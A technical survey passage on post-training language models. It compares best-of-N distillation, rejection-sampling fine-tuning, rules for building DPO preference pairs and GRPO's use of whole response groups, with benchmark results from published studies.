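In one test, a small model wrote film reviews and a classifier rewarded positive ones. The team trained models with each method at several strengths and picked those with the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence. Variational best-of-N produced 50 per cent of these, DPO 42 per cent, and PPO with the usual reward 4 per cent. A summarisation test used a separate, larger reward model as the judge, which is better evidence than a score from the training reward. With N = 100, variational best-of-N beat ordinary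 PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and roughly tied with it at 0.75 and 1, though actual best-of-N sampling did best.

**BoNBoN.** Gui and colleagues add a second term to RFT that also uses the worst of the N responses. In the notation of the DPO loss, where c and d are the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses, the objective is

α × SFT loss on the best response + (1 − α) × (c − d − T)²

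T = (N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

T is the average value of c − d under exact best-of-N, about 18.1 for N = 8. The SFT term minimises the forward KL divergence. The squared term is not a KL divergence, and it pushes c − d towards T for every pair, although the gap varies between pairs under true best-of-N. With the squared term alone, the policy can reach the target by making both responses less probable, as long as the worst one falls further. In the experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The SFT term prevents this by keeping the best response probable.

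With N = 8, BoNBoN reached win rates of around 85 per cent on dialogue, close to the theoretical 89 per cent for best-of-8, with little change in response length. Some of the models that Gui and colleagues trained with DPO or a related method, IPO, won as often only with responses almost twice as long.

Each method did best in its own developers' experiments. BoNBoN performed strongly in Gui and colleagues' experiments but supplied only 4 per cent of the best trade-offs in Amini and colleagues' film-review test. Both groups tested summarisation by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit posts. In that test, Amini and colleagues found BoNBoN competitive only at the two lower sampling temperatures. Gui and colleagues did not test variational best-of-N, so their results don't show how the two methods compare. All three groups found that plain SFT imitates best-of-N poorly.

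### Work since BOND

If a developer keeps distilling best-of-N without restraint, the policy eventually returns only the response that the reward model ranks highest. *Faster WIND* (2024) analyses a restrained version and proves that it converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two competing policies can do better by changing on its own. The paper's algorithm approximates that equilibrium directly. On several benchmarks, it matched or outperformed J-BOND and other methods, with more efficient sampling.

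Other work has changed the selection rule. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) treats RAFT and best-of-N as special cases of a general scheme for accepting samples. One version keeps the top K of M samples, with a smaller K giving stronger selection. The paper applies the scheme to diffusion models, which generate images or molecules by removing noise step by step, and suggests dropping duplicates to keep the accepted set varied.

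Dai and Du attribute a different approach to Chow and colleagues. The developer still uses best-of-N to answer users' requests, and trains the policy to make the best of its N responses as good as possible rather than to imitate best-of-N outputs. Only one of the N responses has to be good, so the others can be unusual.

Whether fine-tuning or best-of-N learns better from limited data depends on the model. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues compare the two mathematically for generating bit strings. If the model can in principle represent the ideal generator, fine-tuning has the advantage because its rate of convergence depends more favourably on response length. If it cannot, the better method depends on how the model falls short. Long responses alone are therefore not a reason to choose best-of-N over fine-tuning.

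### Use in published models

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) made RFT a standard part of training chat models. In a comment on Raschka's online magazine, a reader who had corresponded with the developers said they first generated all K samples for every prompt, then ranked them and fine-tuned the model. Meta used RFT again for Llama 3 in 2024.

With reasoning models, RFT moved to a later stage. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists the training stages of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as supervised training on reasoning, reinforcement learning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and a final stage of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the same pattern for a model for agents in the physical world, and explains that reinforcement learning improves reasoning but is a resource-intensive way to extend it to many tasks. The developers therefore used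 the reinforcement-trained model to generate a large dataset, filtered it, and trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on it. One filter favoured questions on which the sampled answers agreed, to guard against lucky guesses.

RFT can also transfer skills between models. To build an agent that operates phones, computers and websites, *MintAct* (2026) trained a specialist for each domain by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' successful attempts. *Marathoner* (2026) had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses (the software through which a model acts as an agent), then fine-tuned a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model on the attempts that passed every test. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also describes filtering multiple attempts, to train a model that predicts how an agent's environment will respond.

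| Model | Where the responses came from | Draws per prompt | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | The same model after reinforcement learning | 4 | About 1 million |
| *MintAct* | One specialist per domain | 1, or 4 for visual tool use | About 90,000 |
| *Marathoner* | Kimi K3 | 3, one per harness | 40,820 |

These numbers are small compared with the 8 to 512 draws that Stiennon and colleagues used for reranking. The developers spread their sampling over many tasks and filtered out the failures. When MintAct's specialists made a single attempt at a task, the judge could only accept or reject it. The composition rule does not apply to Marathoner either, because its examples came from a different, larger model.

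On-policy distillation is now an alternative to RFT for merging specialist models. The student generates the responses and learns from the probabilities that its teachers assign to them. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the 2026 models that use a version with several teachers. MintAct's student instead trains on its teachers' responses, which corresponds to a forward divergence and leaves the student's own mistakes out of training. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse divergence, so the teachers can correct the mistakes the student makes.

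## Building preference pairs from N responses

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs only the best response, but for DPO the developer must also choose a response to reject. Two hundred responses to a prompt form 19,900 possible pairs, but developers usually train on just one.

### Selected pairs against random pairs

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, tested whether selecting the pair from many responses helps. They used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on different kinds of pairs. For best-of-N pairs, they drew 128 responses to each prompt, chose the one with the highest reward and rejected the one with the lowest. For regularised pairs, they kept the same rejected response but picked the chosen one with a modified score. For random pairs, they drew only two responses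 and ranked them with the reward model.

The modified score is

score(y) = R(y) + λ × average similarity between y and the N responses

R is the reward. Similarity is the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. At λ = 0 the rule is ordinary best-of-N, and at very large λ it picks the most typical response in the sample, whatever its reward. The extra term guards against responses that score highly because of a reward model mistake, if such responses tend to be unusual. Tuning on held-out prompts gave λ = 20 for the reward model in this test. Among the eight scored responses to the question about a costly mistake, response 4 has a reward 0.9 higher than response 1. With λ = 20, the rule would rank response 1 above response 4 if response 1's average similarity to the sample were 0.05 higher than response 4's.

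A separate reward model, Eurus, scored the trained models. Training on random pairs gave scores of 1,140.0 on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and 1,556.9 and 433.3 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Best-of-N pairs gave significantly higher scores on all three, and regularised pairs did better still. Because the selected pairs took 64 times as many draws as the random ones and differed from them in both the chosen and the rejected response, the test shows that the whole procedure works but not which part of it matters.

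In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare two methods that use much closer amounts of compute. They trained four models either on two random draws ranked by a reward model or on the best and worst of five draws. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions. A language model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4, and a statistical correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

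| Starting model | Before DPO | Two random draws | Best and worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on chats | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on chats | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |

Sampling three more responses per prompt raised the win rate by 13 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but by only one point for the fine-tuned Mistral model, so random pairs already provided most of the benefit for Mistral.

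*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that random pairs were as good as selected ones, but its selection rule was meant to save labels and did not use the judge's scores. The rule finds the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then picks the pairs that the policy separates most strongly. A judge labels the pairs only afterwards. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the rule gave no consistent gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long per training cycle, though it did prevent some training runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from collapsing. The study leaves open whether choosing pairs by reward helps.

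### What each rule teaches

The next table shows the two responses' average rewards under each rule, in standard deviations from the mean. It assumes rewards are normally distributed.

| Pairing rule | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random draws | +0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 |
| Best against random, N = 5 | +1.16 | −0.29 | 1.45 |
| Best against worst, N = 5 | +1.16 | −1.16 | 2.33 |
| Best against worst, N = 200 | +2.75 | −2.75 | 5.49 |
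| Fixed positions | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Best of 200 against worst of five | +2.75 | −1.16 | 3.91 |

Because the DPO loss ignores the size of the reward gap, a pairing rule affects training only through which responses it places in each role, and how often. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the loss when a rule draws the two responses independently:

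π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × ( p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y) )^(1/β)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and p_chosen(y) and p_rejected(y) are the probabilities that the rule picks y as the chosen response and as the rejected response. DPO thus favours responses that appear more often as chosen than as rejected.

Suppose the chosen response is the best of N draws and the rejected one is a fresh random draw. A response that outranks a share F of draws is N × F^(N−1) times as likely to be chosen as to be rejected. At β = 1, this makes DPO's target exactly the best-of-N distribution. If the rejected response is instead the worst of another N draws, the ratio becomes (F / (1 − F))^(N−1). With N = 5, the first rule multiplies the odds of a response at the 90th percentile against one at the median by about 10, and the second multiplies them by 6,561. Setting β = 0.1, a common choice, raises both factors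 to the tenth power, so best-against-random with N = 5 has the same target as best-of-41.

In practice both responses usually come from the same N draws, so the chosen one always has the higher reward. The loss then has no minimum, because the policy can always reduce it by separating the two responses further. Developers stop after one or a few passes through the data, so the formula describes the direction of training better than its end point.

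When best-against-worst pairs are built with a large N, such as 200, a response of median quality practically never appears as the chosen or the rejected response. Pan and colleagues prove that a response missing from the pairs would get no training signal if DPO could adjust the probability of each response separately. Language models cannot do this, because all responses share the same parameters. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that after one training step on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. After one step on a whole batch, many chosen responses became less probable, which they attribute partly to updates from one pair affecting others.

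Because of this spillover, the frequency of each kind of pair can determine whether DPO helps. In an example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. When all three pairs were equally common, DPO raised the average reward from 1 to 1.17, but with another mix of pairs the average fell to about 0.90. The harm comes from comparisons between the first and third responses, which make the first more likely and the second, the best response, less likely. Pairing only the best response with the worst would leave those comparisons out.

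### Best against worst as N grows

Published pipelines commonly pair the best and worst of a few responses. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) adopts this rule and cites evidence that five samples per prompt are enough for significant gains. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that drew four responses per prompt and used another language model to score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The pipeline also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy would not simply learn a preference about length.

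Xiao and colleagues tested whether sampling more responses would improve these pairs. They drew between 5 and 200 responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, at a temperature of 0.8. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the responses. They repeated the experiment with all four models in the first table.

The trained models did not steadily improve when more responses were sampled, even though larger samples contain better responses to choose from. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate was 45.2 per cent with 5 responses, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and, in an additional run, 42.0 with 400. The fine-tuned Llama model's results fluctuated without clearly improving. Both Mistral models eventually declined, though the Instruct version improved slightly first.

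Xiao and colleagues took 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards. They picked seven responses: the one with the lowest reward, the one with the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses form 21 pairs, and the team trained a policy on each pairing from each of four starting models, for 84 policies.

Choosing the response at μ + 2σ and rejecting the one at μ − 2σ gave the best results in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reached 48.18 per cent, about 3 points more than the usual method of pairing the best and worst of five responses. Pairing responses of similar quality was much less effective, and choosing at μ + 2σ and rejecting at μ + σ gave only 34.63 per cent. No pairing made a model worse than it was before DPO.

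A further run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt shows the effect of the rejected response most clearly:

| Rejected response | Win rate, highest reward chosen | Win rate, μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Xiao and colleagues' claim that rejection at μ − 2σ is crucial. When the highest-reward response was the chosen one, rejecting anywhere from μ − 2σ to the mean gave win rates within a point of each other. With 805 questions, the standard error of a single win rate could be as large as 1.8 points. The large drops in win rate came from rejecting the very worst response or one nearly as good as the chosen response.

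The 3-point advantage over the usual rule is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues followed the training set-up of Meng and colleagues, who had reported a win rate of 48.2 per cent for the same starting model with DPO and five samples. Xiao and colleagues obtained only 45.2 per cent from the usual rule, and their best pairing with 200 samples just matched the earlier figure.

They attribute the decline to overfitting. Of the six pairings whose training loss they plotted, best-against-worst reached the lowest loss but did not produce the best policy. They argue that the reward gap grows with N until the policy has almost nothing left to learn from the loss. Since the reward gap does not enter the DPO loss, this argument works only if a wide gap also makes the two responses easier for the policy to tell apart, as the low training loss suggests it does.

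The wider reward gap alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of 7 points. If rewards are normally distributed, rejecting the lowest of 400 responses instead of one at μ − 2σ widens the gap by only about a fifth. The worst of several hundred responses may often be defective, for example by breaking off early or repeating itself. A policy would quickly learn to avoid such text, and would then learn little from the pair about the difference between a good answer and an ordinary one.

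### Rejecting the worst of five

Xiao and colleagues used their findings to devise a simple rule for larger samples. The developer draws n responses, chooses the best of them, and rejects the worst of five picked at random from the n. At n = 5 this is the usual rule of pairing the best response with the worst. As n grows, the chosen response improves while the rejected one stays about equally bad.

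If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five responses is not a close proxy for a reward two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ), although it has been described as an effective one. Its reward is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it falls below μ − 2σ only about 11 per cent of the time. A developer would have to take the worst of about 27 responses to reach μ − 2σ on average.

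The rule can work without selecting a response at that position. The worst of five responses falls between μ − 2σ and the mean about 86 per cent of the time, and in the 400-sample run, rejected responses from anywhere in that range worked almost equally well when paired with the best response. Taking the worst of a small sample mainly keeps extreme failures out of the data.

In the experiments, win rates rose for all four models as n increased from 5 to 200, although some gains slowed and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell slightly between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, Skywork, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose and then levelled off. Its scores on four academic benchmarks, including school mathematics and truthfulness, stayed at or above those of the untrained model. However, the 49.1 per cent that Xiao and colleagues report when comparing their method with earlier work matches the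 result for the model trained with rejection at μ − 2σ in the 400-sample run, so that comparison is not evidence for the worst-of-five rule.

### Why the chosen response matters more

The worst-of-five rule uses its extra draws only for the chosen response. Pan and colleagues provide the most careful evidence for this approach. They collected five responses to each prompt from several sources, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The model's win rate before this training was 12.7 per cent.

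| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the gains were 5.7 and 1.3 points. Using the worst response as the rejected one did no harm here, unlike in Xiao and colleagues' larger samples, perhaps because it was the worst of only five.

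Both changes also widen the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effects of quality and gap size. Improving the chosen response while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen response added only 0.8 to 1.4. A large gap therefore seems to help mainly because rules that produce one also tend to select a higher-quality chosen response.

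Pan and colleagues also prove that if the chosen responses stay fixed, the rejected ones come from the current policy and β is small, the DPO update is approximately a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) update on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drift. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for SFT on the same chosen responses.

Those results seem to conflict with the poor performance of plain SFT on best-of-N samples, but the source of the responses may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues' chosen responses came largely from outside the policy and could contain much that the policy would rarely write. When the chosen response is instead the best of a few samples from the policy, it is still typical of the policy's output, and the rejected response helps by showing which features made the chosen one better.

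In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on responses from the policy itself. They drew 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. SFT on the best response left the AlpacaEval win rate unchanged at 60.2 per cent. DPO raised it to 72.5 per cent when the best response was paired with the worst, and to 70.0 when the best was paired with a random one. (This older version of AlpacaEval uses a weaker opponent, so its win rates are higher.) On prompts from *WebGPT*, the two DPO rules reached 69.2 and 69.9 per cent, respectively. The standard errors were about 2.6 points, so the two rules were indistinguishable on this benchmark.

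Pan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the rejected response matters little. Khaki and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because they also used MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10. On this benchmark, best-against-random scored 5.07 and 5.04 on the two prompt sets, below both best-against-worst (5.34 and 5.24) and the starting model (5.12). They suggest that a randomly rejected response is sometimes too good, which makes training noisy. Rejecting the worst of a small sample avoids this problem without requiring additional responses.

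### When a better chosen response speeds up training

Kim and colleagues analyse how the benefit of best-of-K sampling depends on the quality of the current policy. In their simplified model, a response is a single number, its reward falls with the squared distance from a target, and the policy draws responses from a normal distribution. The policy's error δ is the distance between its average response and the target, measured in standard deviations of the policy. Each pair contains the best of K draws and one more independent draw. A simulated judge usually prefers the response with the higher reward.

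One of their measures is the curvature of the loss, which shows how sharply the loss responds to changes in the policy. Higher curvature generally makes the right direction easier to find. Compared with two ordinary draws, best-of-K multiplies the curvature by

(1 + E[ε²]) / 2

where ε is the distance of the best draw from the policy's average, in standard deviations, and E denotes the expected value. For an ordinary draw, E[ε²] is 1. If the policy is three standard deviations off target and K is large enough for the best draw to land near the target, E[ε²] is about 9 and the curvature is five times as high. If the policy is already on target, the best draws cluster around its average. E[ε²] is then at most 0.5, and the curvature falls by at least a quarter.

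Their other measure is an upper limit on the size of each update, which depends on the expected distance between the two responses. This distance grows roughly in proportion to δ when the policy is far from the target, and is at least 0.80 when the policy is close. For two ordinary draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected distance is 2/√π, or about 1.13, and Kim and colleagues' general formula gives the same value at K = 1. However, they compare 0.80 with 1/√π, or about 0.56, which makes best-of-K appear to raise the limit even near the target. With the correct value, best-of-K lowers both measures near the target. For very large K, it raises them only when the policy is off by about one standard deviation or more.

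The analysis therefore favours best-of-K early in training and on prompts that the policy answers badly. The analysis assumes that each prompt has a single ideal response, which is seldom true of open-ended prompts. In a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the model's own highest-scoring samples produced a policy that won 52.7 per cent of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. After a second round with new samples from that policy, the win rate rose to 58.6 per cent, though the second policy had also received more training.

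### Keeping more than one pair per prompt

A developer who has scored 16 responses can form 120 pairs from them. Khaki and colleagues' own method, RS-DPO, keeps every pair with a sufficiently large reward gap:

σ( (reward of chosen − reward of rejected) / τ ) > η

With τ = 1, a threshold of η = 0.85 requires a reward gap of at least 1.73. The eight scored responses to the question about a costly mistake form 28 pairs, of which 8 qualify, and each of those includes either the best or the worst response. A prompt yields many pairs when its rewards are widely spread and none when all its responses score about the same.

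On the Anthropic prompts, this threshold kept 32,640 of about 1.2 million possible pairs. The model trained on them scored 5.49 on MT-Bench and won 74.2 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons. Training on a single best-against-worst pair per prompt gave 5.34 and 72.5 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 almost doubled the data and raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 79.7 per cent, but reduced the MT-Bench score to 5.36. Much of the advantage over best-against-worst pairs seems to come from the amount of data. When Khaki and colleagues cut the dataset to one pair per prompt on average, with a threshold of 0.90, the MT-Bench score was 5.37, almost the same as with best-against-worst pairs.

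Statistical rejection sampling aims for pairs in which both responses are good. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, point out that the best data for estimating DPO's target, the exponential tilt, would be pairs drawn from that target itself. They approximate such pairs by drawing 64 responses from the reference policy and accepting each one with probability

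exp( (r − r_max) / β )

where r_max is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted. They continue until they have eight responses, and a reward model then labels pairs of them. With their setting of β = 0.5, response 4 in the running example, with a reward of 2.1, would be certain to pass. Response 1, at 1.2, would have a 17 per cent chance, and response 6, at −1.5, less than 0.1 per cent. A very large β accepts everything, which gives random pairs. As β approaches 0, the method simply keeps the top eight, so β expresses how far the developer trusts the reward model.

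On summarisation and dialogue tasks, Liu and colleagues' method beat DPO trained directly on existing human preference data, as scored by a separate reward model, language-model judges and human raters. It also beat SLiC, a related method that uses pairs from the reference policy. The policy had only 770 million parameters. *Ada-RS* (2026) applies a similar random acceptance step to whole pairs to teach a model when to reason at length before answering.

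A verifier removes most of these choices, since all passing responses score the same. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to check whether an action on a computer screen had the intended effect. It drew five responses to each of 880 examples and paired correct verdicts with incorrect ones, keeping at most two incorrect responses per example without ranking them. Examples whose verdicts were all correct or all incorrect produced no pairs, and the full set yielded 559 pairs. Some of the chosen responses may still have given a wrong explanation for a correct verdict.

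### Pairs from one model or two

Many public preference datasets pair responses from two different models. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) compared such pairs with pairs from a single model. They used ArmoRM as the reward model and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The win rates below are length-controlled, but come from a different judge than the one Xiao and colleagues used.

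| Source of the pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The model itself, best and worst of five | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, best and worst of five | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B, best and worst of five | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One draw each from Gemma and Mistral, ranked by reward | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| The same draws, with Gemma always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% |

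Pairs from a single model usually worked better than pairs that mixed models, and for the larger model, the policy's own responses were by far the best source. Always choosing the stronger model's response worked worst and left Llama-3.2-1B below its starting point. The reward model scored the response from Gemma, the stronger model, higher only about 70 per cent of the time, so this rule reversed many of its rankings. The rule also taught the policy stylistic habits, such as using emojis, that were more common in the chosen responses.

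The comparison favours single-model pairs, because Huang and Goyal selected those from five draws and allowed each of the two models only one. They later selected the two-model pairs from several draws as well, using a score that rewards a large difference in quality and penalises other differences:

DCRM = ( σ(reward gap) − 0.5 ) / ( edit distance + log-probability gap + 1 )

Edit distance counts the token changes needed to turn one response into the other. The log-probability gap is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference policy. With this selection, the score for two-model pairs rose from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B, which is better than using the best and worst of five responses from the model itself. For Llama-2-7B, it rose only from 14.1 to 16.8 per cent, well short of the 22.4 per cent from the model's own best and worst of five. Lack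 of selection therefore explains the weakness of two-model pairs for Llama-3.2-1B but not for Llama-2-7B.

Pan and colleagues also found that using the policy's own responses helped. Using them for 10 per cent of the data raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent when they were poor.

Across Huang and Goyal's datasets, the average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement from training, against 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Selecting pairs from the policy's own five responses by DCRM, instead of taking the best and worst, raised the win rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 22.8 to 24.8 per cent but made almost no difference for Llama-2-7B. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward gap from the score and selected only for similarity, the win rate of Llama-2-7B dropped to 14.8 per cent, because the two responses in each pair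 differed too little in quality for the policy to learn much from them.

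## Learning from every response instead of the best one

A best-worst pair uses only two of the eight responses to the question about a costly mistake, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains on all eight. The developer has already generated all eight, so GRPO is worth using if the extra responses improve the update.

### How GRPO uses a group

GRPO weights each response by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group mean, and applies that weight to every token in the response. The weights here range from 1.7 for response 4 to −1.9 for response 6. Because GRPO subtracts the group mean, the weights sum to zero, and adding a constant to all eight rewards would not change them.

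If all eight responses open with the same sentence, the updates that raise and lower that sentence's probability nearly cancel, so most of the net update falls on the tokens where good and bad responses differ. Fine-tuning on response 4 alone raises the probability of everything in it, including the shared opening.

With a verifier, the rarer outcome gets the weight with the larger magnitude. If two of eight responses pass, each pass has a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If seven pass, the weights are 0.38 and −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1 per cent at p = 0.5 but 66 per cent at p = 0.05 or 0.95.

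Uniform groups become more common as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement-learning system for reasoning models, reports that the number of prompts with only correct responses kept rising, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made updates noisier. The system samples extra prompts and drops the uniform groups until the batch is full. This let training reach the same performance faster, but generating the dropped groups still uses compute. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids much of this computation by predicting each prompt's pass rate before sampling and keeping only prompts with intermediate rates.

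A prompt that the policy always fails may become solvable later, so SRPO, a method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), removes only prompts whose responses were all correct. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps only prompts on which at least half the responses are wrong. This worked better for its training method than dropping only uniform groups, in which the responses are all correct or all wrong. RL-ZVP learns even from uniform groups. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), it calculates its weights from the policy's uncertainty at each token.

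### Four responses per prompt in mathematics

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much GRPO improves on training with correct responses alone. They took prompts from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampled four responses to each, and graded the responses with a verifier. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Method | Responses used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
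|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Correct only | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Correct only | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs | 48.8% | – |
| Reinforce | All, weighted +1 or −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | All, weighted within the group | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ differs from RAFT in how it reuses a batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the responses. RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it stops raising a token's probability once that ratio passes a limit. The correction added 3.8 points on the Qwen model, while switching from RAFT++ to GRPO added only 0.2. Weighting by the ratio without the limit did worse than plain RAFT. Iterative DPO ran on separate code, so its lower score is weaker evidence than the other results.

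RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed and was overtaken. The entropy of the RAFT++ policy, a measure of how varied its responses are, had fallen much faster. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to lost exploration, since a policy that keeps producing the same reasoning seldom finds better reasoning. Training on failed responses is one way to reduce the problem. Another is to let token probabilities rise by 28 per cent before the limit applies, which kept entropy steadier on the LLaMA model and improved RAFT++ in the later stages.

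Failed responses can also do harm. Reinforce uses all of them, and on the LLaMA model it scored below even plain RAFT. When all four responses to a prompt are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four and has no correct response to make more likely. Leaving out these prompts greatly improved training reward. Leaving out prompts with only correct responses had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation. A version of Reinforce that left out both kinds of prompt averaged 28.5 per cent, about the same as GRPO.

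Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce is that it discards prompts whose sampled responses are all wrong. One of their own results shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Subtracting the group mean, with no other change, also gives those responses zero weight, but it did not improve the reward and moved the policy further from its starting point.

### What failed responses contribute

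In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct responses. They trained another only on its wrong ones, to make those responses less probable. Each prompt had eight responses. The results below are for the test set of MATH, a collection of competition math problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
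|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

A model trained only on incorrect responses nearly matched GRPO's accuracy on a single attempt, with no loss in pass@256 compared with the original model. Training only on correct responses lowered pass@256 by almost six points.

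With unlimited samples, correct-only and wrong-only training should in theory give the same update, because the probabilities of right and wrong responses sum to 1, so raising one total lowers the other. The difference must come from training on a few samples at a time. If the policy already solves a prompt every time, GRPO and wrong-only training make no update on that prompt, while correct-only training keeps raising the probability of whichever solutions were sampled. As in training on unselected draws, the random errors in these updates accumulate, and the policy can drift towards a few solutions. This would help explain the rapid loss of entropy that both Zhu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues observed with correct-only training.

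Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for how one update changes the probabilities of candidate tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the policy samples the first. With a step size of 1, the update changes the probabilities to about 69, 23 and 8.5 per cent if the response was correct, and to 50, 38 and 11 per cent if it was wrong. The penalty therefore moves probability mostly to the second most likely token. When the policy samples a rare wrong token instead, most of the probability goes to the most likely token, so penalties do not always increase variety.

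Penalties therefore work best when the policy's next most likely answer is probably right. On a prompt the policy never solves, a penalty mostly moves probability from one wrong answer to another. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63 per cent of the MATH test problems on the first attempt, while the LLaMA model in the ablation on all-wrong prompts averaged 13 per cent on its benchmarks. This could explain why wrong responses helped in one study and all-wrong prompts hurt in the other.

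Training on failures alone suits tasks in which a rejection is more reliable than a pass. For example, a test suite can prove that a program is faulty but not that it is correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes this approach for such tasks and acknowledges its main weakness, that a penalty does not specify which responses should gain the probability it removes. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random errors.

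### How much each prompt counts

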